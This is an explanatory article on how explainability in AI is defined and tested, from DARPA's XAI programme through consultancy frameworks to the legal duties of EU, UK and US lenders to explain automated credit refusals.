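# Operational definitions of explainability: explaining past decisions, characterising weaknesses and predicting future behaviour

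## What the three-part definition says and where it came from

In artificial intelligence, explainability is the extent to which people can learn, in terms they can use, why a system produces its outputs. The subject has grown with machine learning, in which software derives its rules from example data instead of having a person write them. Such a system can be accurate even when its builders cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Engineers, lawyers and regulators all want explainability, but they mean rather different things by it.

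A loan decision shows the difference between the three parts. A bank uses a model to score applicants, and the model rejects one of them. The applicant asks why. The bank asks where the model errs, both in rejecting people who would have repaid and in accepting people who then default. The public authority that supervises the bank asks what the model will do next year with new applicants.

One definition that covers all three questions comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which ran an Explainable AI (XAI) programme from 2017 to 2021. Consultancies later adapted the definition for their clients.

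### DARPA's definition

Gunning and Aha give the standard statement of the definition in their 2019 article, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. David Gunning had managed the programme and David Aha led its evaluation. They write that explainable AI systems can give a user the reasons for what they do, describe what they do well and badly, and "convey an understanding of how they will behave in the future". The programme's web page, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, uses almost the same words and already had them in October 2016, so the definition predates the research it was meant to guide.

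An earlier draft of the definition had a fourth item. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which presented the plan to prospective contractors in August 2016, Gunning (2016) listed an explanation of individual decisions, an understanding of overall strengths and weaknesses, an understanding of future behaviour, and a way to correct the system's mistakes, followed by "perhaps" in brackets. The later definition left out correction, which remained an optional addition.

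The same slides list six questions a user might ask a system: why it did something, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. None of them is about what the system will do next. The closest is the question about trust, but a person could answer that from a good record of past performance without being able to predict any single decision.

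DARPA also had a particular user in mind. Gunning and Aha's examples are an intelligence analyst, who must decide whether to follow up a system's recommendation, and an operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a mission. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), written for bidders, describes this user as an expert in the subject matter but not in machine learning, and adds that explanations need not adapt to differences in expertise. In the bank, the loan officer fits that description. The applicant is usually not an expert in credit, and the supervisor never uses the model. Anyone who applies this defence definition to lending therefore has to decide again who needs to understand the system.

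### A cause, a map of errors and a forecast

Explaining the refusal means finding what caused that one decision. Suppose debt payments take 45% of the applicant's income, and the model would have approved her at 40%. She can understand that reason and perhaps act on it.

A bank could explain every refusal perfectly and still not know which refusals were mistakes, or what its error rate is among, say, the self-employed. To find out, it needs information from outside the model about who repaid, for many borrowers sorted into groups, so it can see where the errors cluster. Mistaken refusals are hard to identify because the bank has no repayment records for the people it refused.

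The supervisor needs different information to forecast the model's decisions. Suppose one model refuses everyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, and another refuses such people only if they have been in their job for less than two years. The applicant has been in her job for one year, so both models refuse her, and both would have approved her if her debts had been lower. Next year a man applies with the same debt-to-income ratio and ten years in his job. The first model refuses him and the second approves him. The correct explanation of the earlier refusal fits both models, so the supervisor cannot predict the man's result from that explanation alone.

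Someone who knew the whole rule could work out the cause of any refusal and predict the decision on any application. But they still couldn't fully answer the supervisor's question, because the bank may retrain the model before next year, and a recession may bring in applicants unlike those in the bank's records.

### How DARPA proposed to test for it

An operational definition states what someone must do or observe for a term to apply, so that another person can check. For example, a bank can always claim to "understand" its model, but it could fail a test that requires its loan officers to predict the model's decisions on fifty new files and get at least forty-five right. DARPA's sentence is not operational, because "convey an understanding" doesn't specify a test. The tests are in the evaluation framework that Gunning presented in 2016 and that Gunning and Aha reprinted. The right-hand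 column below applies this framework to the bank.

| Measure | What the evaluator looks for | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Users rate the explanation as clear and useful | Loan officers say that the reasons are helpful |
| Mental model | Users understand single decisions and the overall model, judge its strengths and weaknesses, and predict what it will do and how to intervene | Officers predict the model's decision on a new application |
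| Task performance | Users make better decisions with the explanation | Officers approve more of the borrowers who go on to repay |
| Trust | Users rely on the system when they should, and not otherwise | Officers overrule the model on the files it gets wrong |
| Correctability (extra credit) | Users identify and correct errors | Officers spot a faulty rule and have it changed |

The clause about future behaviour had a test from the beginning, which the framework calls "'What will it do' prediction", but it was only one of five items under the heading of mental models. The test is also narrower than the clause. Gunning and Aha describe it in their list of measures as the ability to predict the system's behaviour "in new situations", which an experimenter can present right away. It can therefore measure whether someone predicts how the system will treat the bank's next applicant, but not whether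 they can predict how it will behave in next year's economy.

Gunning and Aha held that no automatic score could replace experiments with people, because an explanation is effective only if it helps someone. Their design compared four conditions: the system without explanations, the system with an explanation of every decision, the system with partial explanations, and a conventional system that could not explain itself. Comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates what the explanations contribute. Comparing it with the conventional system shows whether making a model explainable reduces its performance. Many papers on explainable AI don't include such experiments, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, which describes an attempt to count those that do.

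It makes sense to keep satisfaction apart from the rest, because people can believe an explanation helps them when it doesn't. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023), an account by researchers outside the programme, describes an experiment on matching submitted papers to suitable reviewers. Participants saw text highlighted by popular explanation methods. Most believed the highlighting helped, but their decisions were statistically worse. A bank that asked its loan officers only whether they liked the explanations could have the same problem without noticing.

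### What the programme found

By the end of the programme, its teams had run studies with about 12,700 participants, some 1,900 of them guided by a researcher and the rest working alone online. Turek, who succeeded Gunning as programme manager, summed up the lessons in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were most useful when the system was wrong and in unusual cases, though the effort of reading them could hinder users. The programme had planned to give every team common test problems but chose to cover a wider range of domains instead, so its results do not give a single figure for how much explanations help.

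The most informative study on prediction is *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, a DARPA-funded team at Oregon State University. They had 124 people watch an AI agent play a simple strategy game in which it controlled a tank and chose which of four quadrants to attack. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would do, then saw its choice and any explanation. One group got no explanations. Another got saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen the agent weighted most. A third got bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each option, and the fourth got both maps and bars.

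At the end, everyone wrote down how they thought the agent worked, and the researchers graded these accounts. Only the group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the group with none. When participants predicted the agent's decisions, the reward bars helped more than the maps, but success varied widely from one decision to the next in every group, and Dodge and colleagues found no evidence that any group improved over time. Some decisions were harder to predict than others, so the results don't cleanly measure learning. Still, the task comes close to the supervisor's position, because people who had seen explanations of past decisions had to predict the next one, and the explanations did not make them reliable at it. The study also shows that someone can get better at describing how a system works without being able to predict it reliably.

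In later work, Dodge and colleagues had more success in helping users find weaknesses. They adapted for AI a review procedure that the US Army uses after missions. Users say what they expect the agent to do, watch what it does, and then explain the difference. Of two groups, only one followed the procedure. That group filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, against 6.3 for the other, and found significantly more of the agent's ten known reasoning flaws, with a smaller share of false alarms. Both groups had the same explanations, so the gain came from the procedure.

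Turek reports a more hopeful result on prediction, from a study of software that detects a collapsed lung in medical images. The software showed users example images selected to teach them why it had reached its decision. Radiologists predicted the software's answer better than they could identify the condition themselves. This shows that experts can predict a model's output, presumably including some of its mistakes. But the result compares predicting the software with diagnosing the patient. To credit the explanations, one would need to know how well the radiologists would have predicted the software without the examples.

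The programme's systems were mostly image classifiers, question-answering systems and game-playing agents of the late 2010s. Its framework has lasted better than its results, because the distinction between liking an explanation, understanding a system and predicting its behaviour applies to any model.

### Terms for the loan case

A *local* explanation concerns one output, such as why this applicant was refused. A *global* explanation describes how the model treats applicants in general, such as by weighing debt more heavily than income. Some of DARPA's teams worked at both levels. Even a global explanation doesn't show where the model makes errors, because it describes what the model does and not whether the results are right.

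Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some banks use a scorecard, a sheet of points for income, debts and so on, which a loan officer can add up by hand. The sum that produces the decision also explains it. Nobody can do this with a large neural network, so the bank may run a separate program that alters the application (a little more income, a little less debt) and records which changes affect the answer. An explanation is *post hoc* if it is produced afterwards by a method separate from the computation behind the output. Gunning and Aha saw a tension between accuracy and explainability, with the best-performing methods often the hardest to explain. This makes post hoc methods attractive because the bank can keep its most accurate model and use a separate method to explain it.

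This creates a risk to *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually determined the output. If the bank tells the applicant that her debts were too high when the model based its decision on her postcode, the explanation is clear and plausible but unfaithful. None of DARPA's measures is called faithfulness. The closest one in Gunning and Aha is the user's own rating of an explanation's accuracy, but an applicant who sees only the explanation has no basis for rating it. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing, warns that plausible-seeming explanations could mislead users about how well a system works.

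The last pair of terms, *explainability* and *interpretability*, causes the most confusion. The Royal Society's briefing says that "interpretable" suggests some understanding of how the technology works, and "explainable" suggests that a wider range of users can understand why or how it reached a conclusion, but it acknowledges that usage is inconsistent. MIT Lincoln Laboratory treats the two words as synonyms. Gunning and Aha chose "explainable" for the programme to signal an interest in human psychology, then used "interpretable models" for one of its technical strategies.

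Here explainability keeps the broad sense given at the start, and interpretability means the extent to which people can understand the model's internal workings. Technical interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal representations and computations. A system can have either property without the other. A bank might give applicants clear and accurate reasons for their refusals even though nobody understands the network that produced them. A research team might trace part of that network in detail and still be unable to give an applicant an explanation she could use.

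## How consultancies turn the definition into requirements

Accenture Federal Services, the part of the consultancy Accenture that works for the US government, included all three parts of the definition in a report for federal agencies. According to FedTech's *How AI Will Reshape the Federal Workforce* (2019), Accenture defined explainable AI as systems that can give the reasons for their decisions, show where their decision-making is strong or weak, and "convey an understanding of how they will behave in the future".

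That is very close to DARPA's wording, but FedTech's article names no source for it, and Accenture may not have taken it from DARPA. The practical advice was narrower than the definition. Dominic Delmolino, the company's chief technology officer, told FedTech that a tool might justify a recommendation by showing that the agency had taken the same action in similar circumstances over the past two years. An employee would learn the reason for the recommendation, but not how often the earlier actions had been mistakes or what the tool would do in new circumstances. The report also recommended continuous monitoring, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Accenture Federal Services Report*, a trade-press summary.

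### The definitions compared

Accenture's more recent advice concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *How public-safety leaders can build trust in AI agents* (Slessor, Tang and Connolly, 2026) addresses police forces and similar bodies. Accenture published it with a note that it reflects the authors' views and not the company's official position.

The other texts come from two large consultancies, a professional body and Gartner (2026), which sells technology research and advice. PwC published a white paper, *The $15 trillion question*, which cites surveys from 2017, and a companion web page, *Explainable AI*. McKinsey's *Building AI trust* dates from November 2024. ACCA's *Explainable AI* (2020) comes from the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, whose members may have to audit a model's decisions.

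| Text | Reasons for decisions | Strengths and weaknesses | Future behaviour | Audience | Test of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture Federal Services, 2019 (history) | Yes | Yes | Yes | US federal agencies | None in the definition |
| Slessor and colleagues, 2026 | Yes, from records made at the time | Partly: the records can expose systematic errors | No: monitoring takes its place | Police and other public-safety bodies | Alerts at preset thresholds, with no values given |
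| Gartner, 2026 | Partly: the definition covers describing the model | Yes, and possible biases | Yes | Companies that use generative AI | None: a list of steps to take |
| PwC | Yes | A benefit, outside the definition | Under "model transparency", outside the definition | Executives, managers, developers, users, society | Comparison with PwC's own "leading practice" |
| McKinsey, 2024 | Yes | A purpose: finding bias and inaccuracy | No | Six groups, from executives to regulators | None: a call for shared benchmarks |
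| ACCA, 2020 | Yes | A use: finding where a model may struggle | No | Accountants, finance staff, policymakers | None: an argument against fixed thresholds |

All the texts deal with reasons in some form, and McKinsey's definition has hardly changed on this point. McKinsey's *Why businesses need explainable AI*, written while the EU's AI law was still a draft, defined explainability as the capacity to express why a system reached a particular decision. The 2024 article still centres on why a model produces a given output.

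Weaknesses mostly appear as something a company might discover once it has the reasons for a model's decisions. ACCA gives a simplified example of a model that looks for suspicious transactions. Its training data came from full-time staff, and it learned to treat entries made outside office hours as a warning sign. When the company applied the model to everyone, it flagged large numbers of legitimate entries by shift workers. A list of the model's main factors would have shown the timestamp near the top. But an accountant would recognise this as an error only if they knew the company had shift workers, which the explanation doesn't mention.

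Consultancies leave out the clause on predicting future behaviour more often than the other two. PwC keeps a version of it as "model transparency", which means telling users about the model's structure, its training data and its test results, "from which likely behaviour can be inferred". PwC regards this as basic information that users need whether or not the system is explainable. That seems right for the bank, since a supervisor can probably predict next year's decisions better from test results on thousands of past applicants than from the reasons for one refusal.

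### Monitoring in place of prediction

Gartner defines explainable AI as the ability to describe a model, show its strengths and weaknesses, predict its likely behaviour and identify possible biases. The same announcement also covers *observability*, which means monitoring a language model in use. Observability tools track response times, costs and how often the model's answers contain invented facts or bias.

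Gartner analyst Pankaj Prasad distinguishes explainable AI from observability. Explainable AI shows why a model responded in a certain way and makes the output auditable. Observability shows whether people can rely on the response and "ensures the model behaves as expected over time". Although the definition includes prediction, Prasad assigns later behaviour to observability.

Suppose the bank uses a language model to draft its refusal letters. Gartner recommends that companies require a trace for every high-impact use, recording the model's reasoning steps and the source data behind each output. The trace for one letter might show which lending policy the model drew on, provided that the recorded steps accurately reflect how the model produced the letter. Monitoring might show that errors in the letters doubled in March. The bank could not have used it to predict this in February, but it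 can stop sending faulty letters sooner because of it. Gartner also recommends running accuracy and safety checks before each new version goes into use. These checks give some evidence about future behaviour, but they do so by testing the model, which doesn't require an explanation of it.

Gartner predicts that the growing importance of explainable AI will raise investment in observability to 50% of generative AI deployments by 2028, from 15% in 2026. The announcement doesn't explain how Gartner arrived at either figure and refers readers to a report for paying clients. Gartner sells advice on such purchases, so it has an interest in the forecast. Even if the forecast is correct, it would show that companies bought monitoring tools, not that anyone understands the models better.

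Slessor and colleagues go further than Gartner and start from the expectation that agents will develop behaviour people cannot foresee. They ask for retrospective explanations: logs of each step, a record of the instructions in force at the time, and a readable summary for a court or an inquiry. For future behaviour, they propose limits on what an agent may do, continuous monitoring for departures from normal behaviour, and human approval for decisions that affect someone's liberty.

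One of their examples shows how hard the last safeguard is to get right. An agent advises releasing a high-risk person from custody because the case is unlike any it has encountered, yet it reports high confidence. The officer on duty doesn't question the advice, so human approval fails as a safeguard. The logs would help an inquiry afterwards, but the officer needed to know beforehand that the agent was unreliable on unfamiliar cases, which is the kind of information DARPA's clause on strengths and weaknesses requires.

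### How PwC decides how much explanation a use needs

PwC defines explainable AI as a machine learning application that people can interpret well enough to gain "a degree of qualitative, functional understanding". This understanding can be global or local, and PwC says how much is needed depends on the use.

The white paper gives three factors: the need to check that the model makes its predictions as its specification requires, the impact of a mistake, and the system's autonomy. The impact of a mistake is small for an advertisement and large for a medical diagnosis. A system that acts on its own decisions must be understood more fully than one that makes recommendations to a person.

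PwC's web page has a longer list of six criteria:

- the money at stake in a single prediction, and the value of understanding it
- the number of decisions, which might be two billion a day or three a month
- the application's robustness, accuracy and ability to handle unfamiliar data
- the regulation that applies
- the possible effect on the company's reputation
- the potential harm beyond the immediate consequences

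The bank's loan model would score high on most of these, especially if it refused people without a loan officer's review, while a model that chose which customers to send a leaflet would score low. The assessment leads to recommendations for a new system and a gap analysis for an existing one. The gap analysis compares the client's ability to explain its predictions with "PwC leading practice", so PwC supplies both the assessment and the standard. A client that closes the gap has met PwC's standard, but its loan officers may still be unable to anticipate the model's decisions.

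PwC uses the criterion about unfamiliar data to decide how much explanation an application needs. This is a little odd, because someone has to know how well the application generalises before choosing the explanation. DARPA hoped that users would learn such things from the explanation itself.

### What the five-point scale rates

An appendix to PwC's white paper scores types of algorithm from 1 to 5 by how easily an end user can work out why a model made a certain decision, with 5 the easiest. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, get 4. Bayesian networks, which link variables by probabilities, get 3.5. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, and random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, both get 3. Neural networks get 1, and no type gets 5.

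PwC calls the scores subjective, and they don't always match the rest of the paper. The main text describes random forests as "highly interpretable" and says nothing inherently prevents insight into neural networks, though it takes more effort and expertise. PwC credits DARPA for a related chart that ranks types of algorithm by explainability.

The scale can't measure predictive value, partly because it rates types of model rather than individual models. A decision tree with five questions fits on a page and one with five thousand does not, but both score 4 because they are the same type. The larger problem is that a model's new decisions can be hard to predict even when its past ones are easy to explain.

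PwC marks logistic regression down because its equation can get messy, but a loan officer who has the equation and a calculator can work out exactly what the model will decide on any new application. If a neural network approves 98% of applicants, an officer who always predicts approval will be right 98% of the time, even if nobody can say why the network refused the other 2%. That officer can't tell which applicants the network will refuse, so a useful test of prediction would have to include plenty of refusals. With a decision tree, how well an officer can predict decisions depends on how much of the tree they have seen. The path that explains one applicant's refusal may not include the questions that decide the next applicant's case.

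To make the scale measure prediction, PwC would have to test people on particular models, as DARPA planned to. The scores might still be a reasonable guide for a bank that is choosing a type of model and wants to be able to give reasons for its decisions.

### PwC's own account of what feature lists leave out

PwC notes that most explanations list the features that influenced a decision, with their relative importance. Its example is a model that judges whether an investment product suits a customer. Age contributes 15.0, risk profile 13.6, annual income 10.5 and expenditure 9.0, followed by six smaller factors.

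PwC acknowledges that such a list largely ignores how features interact, which limits even the richest explanations of this kind to fairly simple statements. This matters for prediction because, from a list showing that debt and time in a job both counted against a loan applicant, a reader can't tell whether the model refuses people with either problem or only people with both.

PwC also warns about correlated features. Developers often drop one of them, or the model gives nearly all the weight to one, so the explanation doesn't show the uncertainty about which one matters. If the bank's model uses rent as a proxy for income, the explanation will list rent. If rents rise next year while incomes stay flat, anyone who took the explanation literally would misunderstand what the model is detecting.

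PwC describes one remedy, which is to add domain knowledge and generate sentences. For one company, its credit-rating system generated a statement that press mentions of acquisitions were associated with credit strength, given that company's finances. This conditional statement carries more information than a ranking, but PwC reports no test of whether it helped analysts predict the next rating.

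### The case for the lists, and what they lack

These lists do assign responsibility. McKinsey's older article recommends a committee of business, technical, legal and risk staff that sorts uses of AI by sensitivity, sets the standard of explanation for each and keeps a central record of the assessments. If the loan model goes wrong, the bank at least knows who approved it and why.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) provides weak evidence that ownership matters. In its survey of about 500 organisations, those with clear ownership of responsible AI averaged 2.6 on McKinsey's own four-level maturity scale, against 1.8 for those without. Governance is one of the scale's five dimensions, so naming an owner may raise the score by itself. Well-run companies may also name an owner and score well without one causing the other. And because the scale rates a company's practices, a company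 could score well while its loan officers still misunderstand the model.

The lists also help companies focus their effort where mistakes are serious. PwC argues that requiring every system to explain every decision would make systems less efficient and push designers towards less capable ones. *Memorandum Regarding NIST's Draft Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Han and Lucini), Accenture's response to a US standards agency, contrasts a song recommendation, which may need no individual explanation, with a mortgage application, where the reasons are vital. ACCA likewise concludes that companies should find an appropriate level of explainability for each situation "rather than setting fixed thresholds".

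ACCA's argument counts against a single threshold for all uses, but not against a strict threshold for mortgages and a loose one, or none, for songs. Without any threshold, two banks can follow the same list, give their applicants explanations of very different quality and both report that they have complied. The banks also lack a way to measure that quality. McKinsey's 2024 article compares regulation without measurement to a speed limit for a car with no speedometer.

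Han and Lucini list six measures of an explanation that Accenture first proposed in 2018: how much effort it takes to interpret, how concise it is, what someone can do with it, whether another AI system could reuse it, how accurate it is, and how completely it accounts for the decision. None measures whether a reader can predict the system's next decision. The memorandum sets no minimum for any of the six and states that the field has no universally agreed definition of explainability and no agreed benchmarks.

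Without a test, companies may judge explanations by whether people like them. McKinsey's 2024 article lists user confidence and adoption among the benefits of explainability, but in the paper-matching experiment that AIhub described, people felt helped while their decisions got worse. McKinsey's older article cautions that an inaccurate post hoc explanation can give users unwarranted confidence, and ACCA says it would be "a supreme irony" if people escaped one black box by blindly trusting the tool that explains it.

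In its advice on image recognition, PwC suggests an automatic alert whenever a single pixel is the main reason for a decision "by a large margin", since this could be a sign of an attack. This is close to a requirement that a computer could check, but someone would first have to put a number on the margin.

A bank could do the same for its loan model. It might require officers who had studied a month of explained decisions to predict the model's decisions on 50 files, half of them refusals, and get 45 right. It might also require the model's error rate among the self-employed to stay within two percentage points of its overall rate. It could repeat both tests whenever it retrained the model. The numbers would be hard to choose and the tests hard to run. Han and Lucini ask how to sample the audience, what to ask people and what to do when they disagree, and the bank would have to settle these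 questions first.

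## What the law requires when a person asks for reasons

A bank can choose whether to follow PwC's criteria, but it has legal duties to people whose loan applications it refuses. In the EU, the UK and the US, these applicants can require reasons, and each legal system has its own rules on when the bank must give reasons and what it must tell the applicant.

### The GDPR's rules on automated decisions

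Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The regulation allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on contract or consent must still let the applicant ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

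Articles 13, 14 and 15 require the bank to give the applicant "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decision, and to explain its significance and likely consequences for her. Article 13 applies when the bank collects data from her, and Article 14 when it gets data about her from someone else, such as a credit agency. Under Article 15 she can ask for the information herself, and the bank normally has a month to reply. Information given when the bank collects her data can only describe the model in general terms, so Article 15 matters most after a refusal.

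Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, this is so if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. If a bank buys its scores from an agency and refuses everyone below a cut-off, the agency has made an automated decision and owes the applicant an explanation. If a loan officer weighs the score against the applicant's payslips and could decide either way, Article 22 probably does not apply, and neither does the clearest duty to explain.

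### What counts as meaningful information

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU decided what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

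An Austrian court had already ruled in 2019 that the company had told CK too little, and the remaining dispute was about how much it had to tell her. An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the company to disclose the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. With these disclosures, CK could have recalculated her own score and partly worked out other people's.

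The CJEU held that CK had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Giving her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. The complexity of the system did not excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what change to the input would have changed the decision.

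The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. The Vienna court asked whether CK must be able to verify what the company told her. The CJEU replied that she could check her personal data under the general right of access, and that the company must explain how it reached the actual result. The CJEU did not require the company to give her the list of other people's scores. An applicant who suspects that her explanation is false may therefore need a data protection authority or a court to investigate.

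Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the CJEU held that a country may not rule out access in advance like this.

Suppose the bank uses the model described earlier that considers time in a job as well as debts. An adequate answer to the applicant might read:

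> Our system refused your application automatically. It used your monthly income (€2,800), your monthly debt payments (€1,260) and your time in your current job (one year). It refuses applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income if they have been in their job for less than two years. Your debt payments are 45% of your income. The system would have approved you if those payments had been €1,120 or less, or if you had been in your job for two years. You can ask a member of staff to review the decision, send us your comments and contest the result.

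The bank would breach its duty if it told the applicant only that her score was too low, or sent her only the model's code. It would also breach its duty if it blamed her debts when the model had relied on her postcode. A letter that gives the €1,120 figure but doesn't mention her job is a harder case. The letter would be accurate, and the CJEU's suggestion about changes in the data gives the bank some support. But the applicant must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and this letter would omit one of the facts that decided her case.

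### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains a separate right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's current text of *Article 86*, the right arises when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system, called the *deployer*, must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Annex III to the act lists the systems covered, and Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, gives credit scoring as an example.

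A decision can be based on a system's output even if a person makes it, so Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers the loan officer's decision, which falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR. An adequate answer would tell the applicant that the model recommended refusal, that the officer checked her income against her payslips and followed the recommendation, and that her debts and short time in the job were the main reasons. A letter that called the decision "human" and didn't mention the model would breach Article 86.

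Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so the GDPR will continue to govern most fully automated refusals. A legal commentary from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the new right may have little practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. That seems right for automated refusals, but applicants stand to gain more at the many banks that keep a loan officer involved. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The article's wording doesn't mention challenging a decision, so a court would have to accept that this is its purpose before holding deployers to BEUC's standard.

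In July 2026 an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed many of the act's duties for high-risk systems, but not Article 86. The amended timetable, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. For Annex III systems it postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general starting date still applies to it.

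An applicant may still find the right hard to use before then. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, that credit scoring is on the list, and that legislators could have named the article if they had wanted to delay it.

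The bank has another argument in Article 111(2), which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. If a high-risk system was already in use before the Chapter III date, the act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. If the bank's model was in use in late 2026 and its design stays much the same, the bank may owe no explanation under Article 86 even in 2028. This is probably its better argument, because it rests on an express exception. The European Commission and the EU's data protection board are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in June 2026 that the final version might come by the end of the year.

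### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in the same package as the AI Omnibus. One would change the exception that allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract. At present, a loan applicant can object that the bank didn't need to automate the decision because a loan officer could have made it. Under the proposal, the bank could rely on the exception even if a person could have made the decision. The applicant would keep her right to an explanation but would find it harder to argue that the bank should not have automated the decision.

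Another proposal could affect the explanation itself. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour and a critic of the package, the Commission wanted to allow access requests only for data protection purposes. An applicant who suspected an error in her data would clearly qualify, but she might not if she wanted to know how to get approved next time.

Neither change was law by early November 2026. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. In the Council's version, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a bank could treat a request as excessive if it could show "an abusive intention", such as repeated requests meant only to cause harm. That test would be unlikely to block an applicant who wanted to reapply. When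 The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported the Council's decision, the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position. Once it has, the two institutions must agree on a final text. Until they do, Article 22 remains as it was in CK's case.

### The UK's rules and the regulator's six types of explanation

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed the rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. The new rules cover significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". A lender no longer needs to show contractual necessity, legal authorisation or consent unless it uses especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity data. It must give the applicant information about the decision and let her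 comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

She can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. UK courts may take the CJEU's 2025 judgment into account but don't have to follow it. The letter above would probably be adequate in the UK too. A bank would breach the rules if it gave no information about an automated refusal, or if the person who reviewed it had no power to change it. If a loan officer approved every recommendation without looking at the file, that would not count as meaningful involvement, so the safeguards would apply.

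The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gave more detailed advice in *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), written with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. The guidance is not law. It describes six types of explanation, which are applied here to the refused loan.

| Type | What it covers | What the bank might tell the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language | Her debt payments were too high for someone with one year in her job |
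| Responsibility | Who built and runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review | The lending team runs the model, and a named officer handles reviews |
| Data | The data used in the decision and in building the model | Her income, debts and job history, and the repayment records of past borrowers |
| Fairness | The steps taken to avoid bias, and whether she was treated equitably | How applicants in similar circumstances fared, and how the bank checks for bias |
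| Safety and performance | The steps taken to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust | How often the model errs, and how the bank monitors it |
| Impact | The effects on her and on society, and how the organisation considered them | What the refusal means for her, and when she can reapply |

The regulator advises organisations to choose and order these types according to the setting and the audience. It also distinguishes explaining the result from explaining the process, meaning the steps an organisation took to design and run its system properly. Four of the types have no clear counterpart in the CJEU's judgment, which concerned the reasoning and the data.

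In DARPA's terms, the rationale explanation gives the reasons for a past decision, and the safety and performance explanation comes closest to describing strengths and weaknesses. A bank could provide all six explanations without enabling the applicant to predict the model's next decision. She could use an error rate of 5% to judge roughly how far to trust the model in general, but not to work out whether her own refusal was one of the errors.

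### Adverse-action notices in the US

In the US, the duty to give reasons applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an *adverse-action notice* within 30 days of receiving a completed application. In the notice, the lender must either give the specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days.

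A lender must give the principal reasons for a refusal. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant wouldn't understand how it relates to creditworthiness, but doesn't have to explain how or why it counted against her.

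The notice for the refused loan could therefore be very short. "Excessive obligations in relation to income" and "length of employment" both appear on the regulation's sample form, and together they would probably be enough. The applicant would learn that her debts were too high but not that the limit was 40%. If the model had relied on her postcode, the bank would break the law by leaving that out of the notice.

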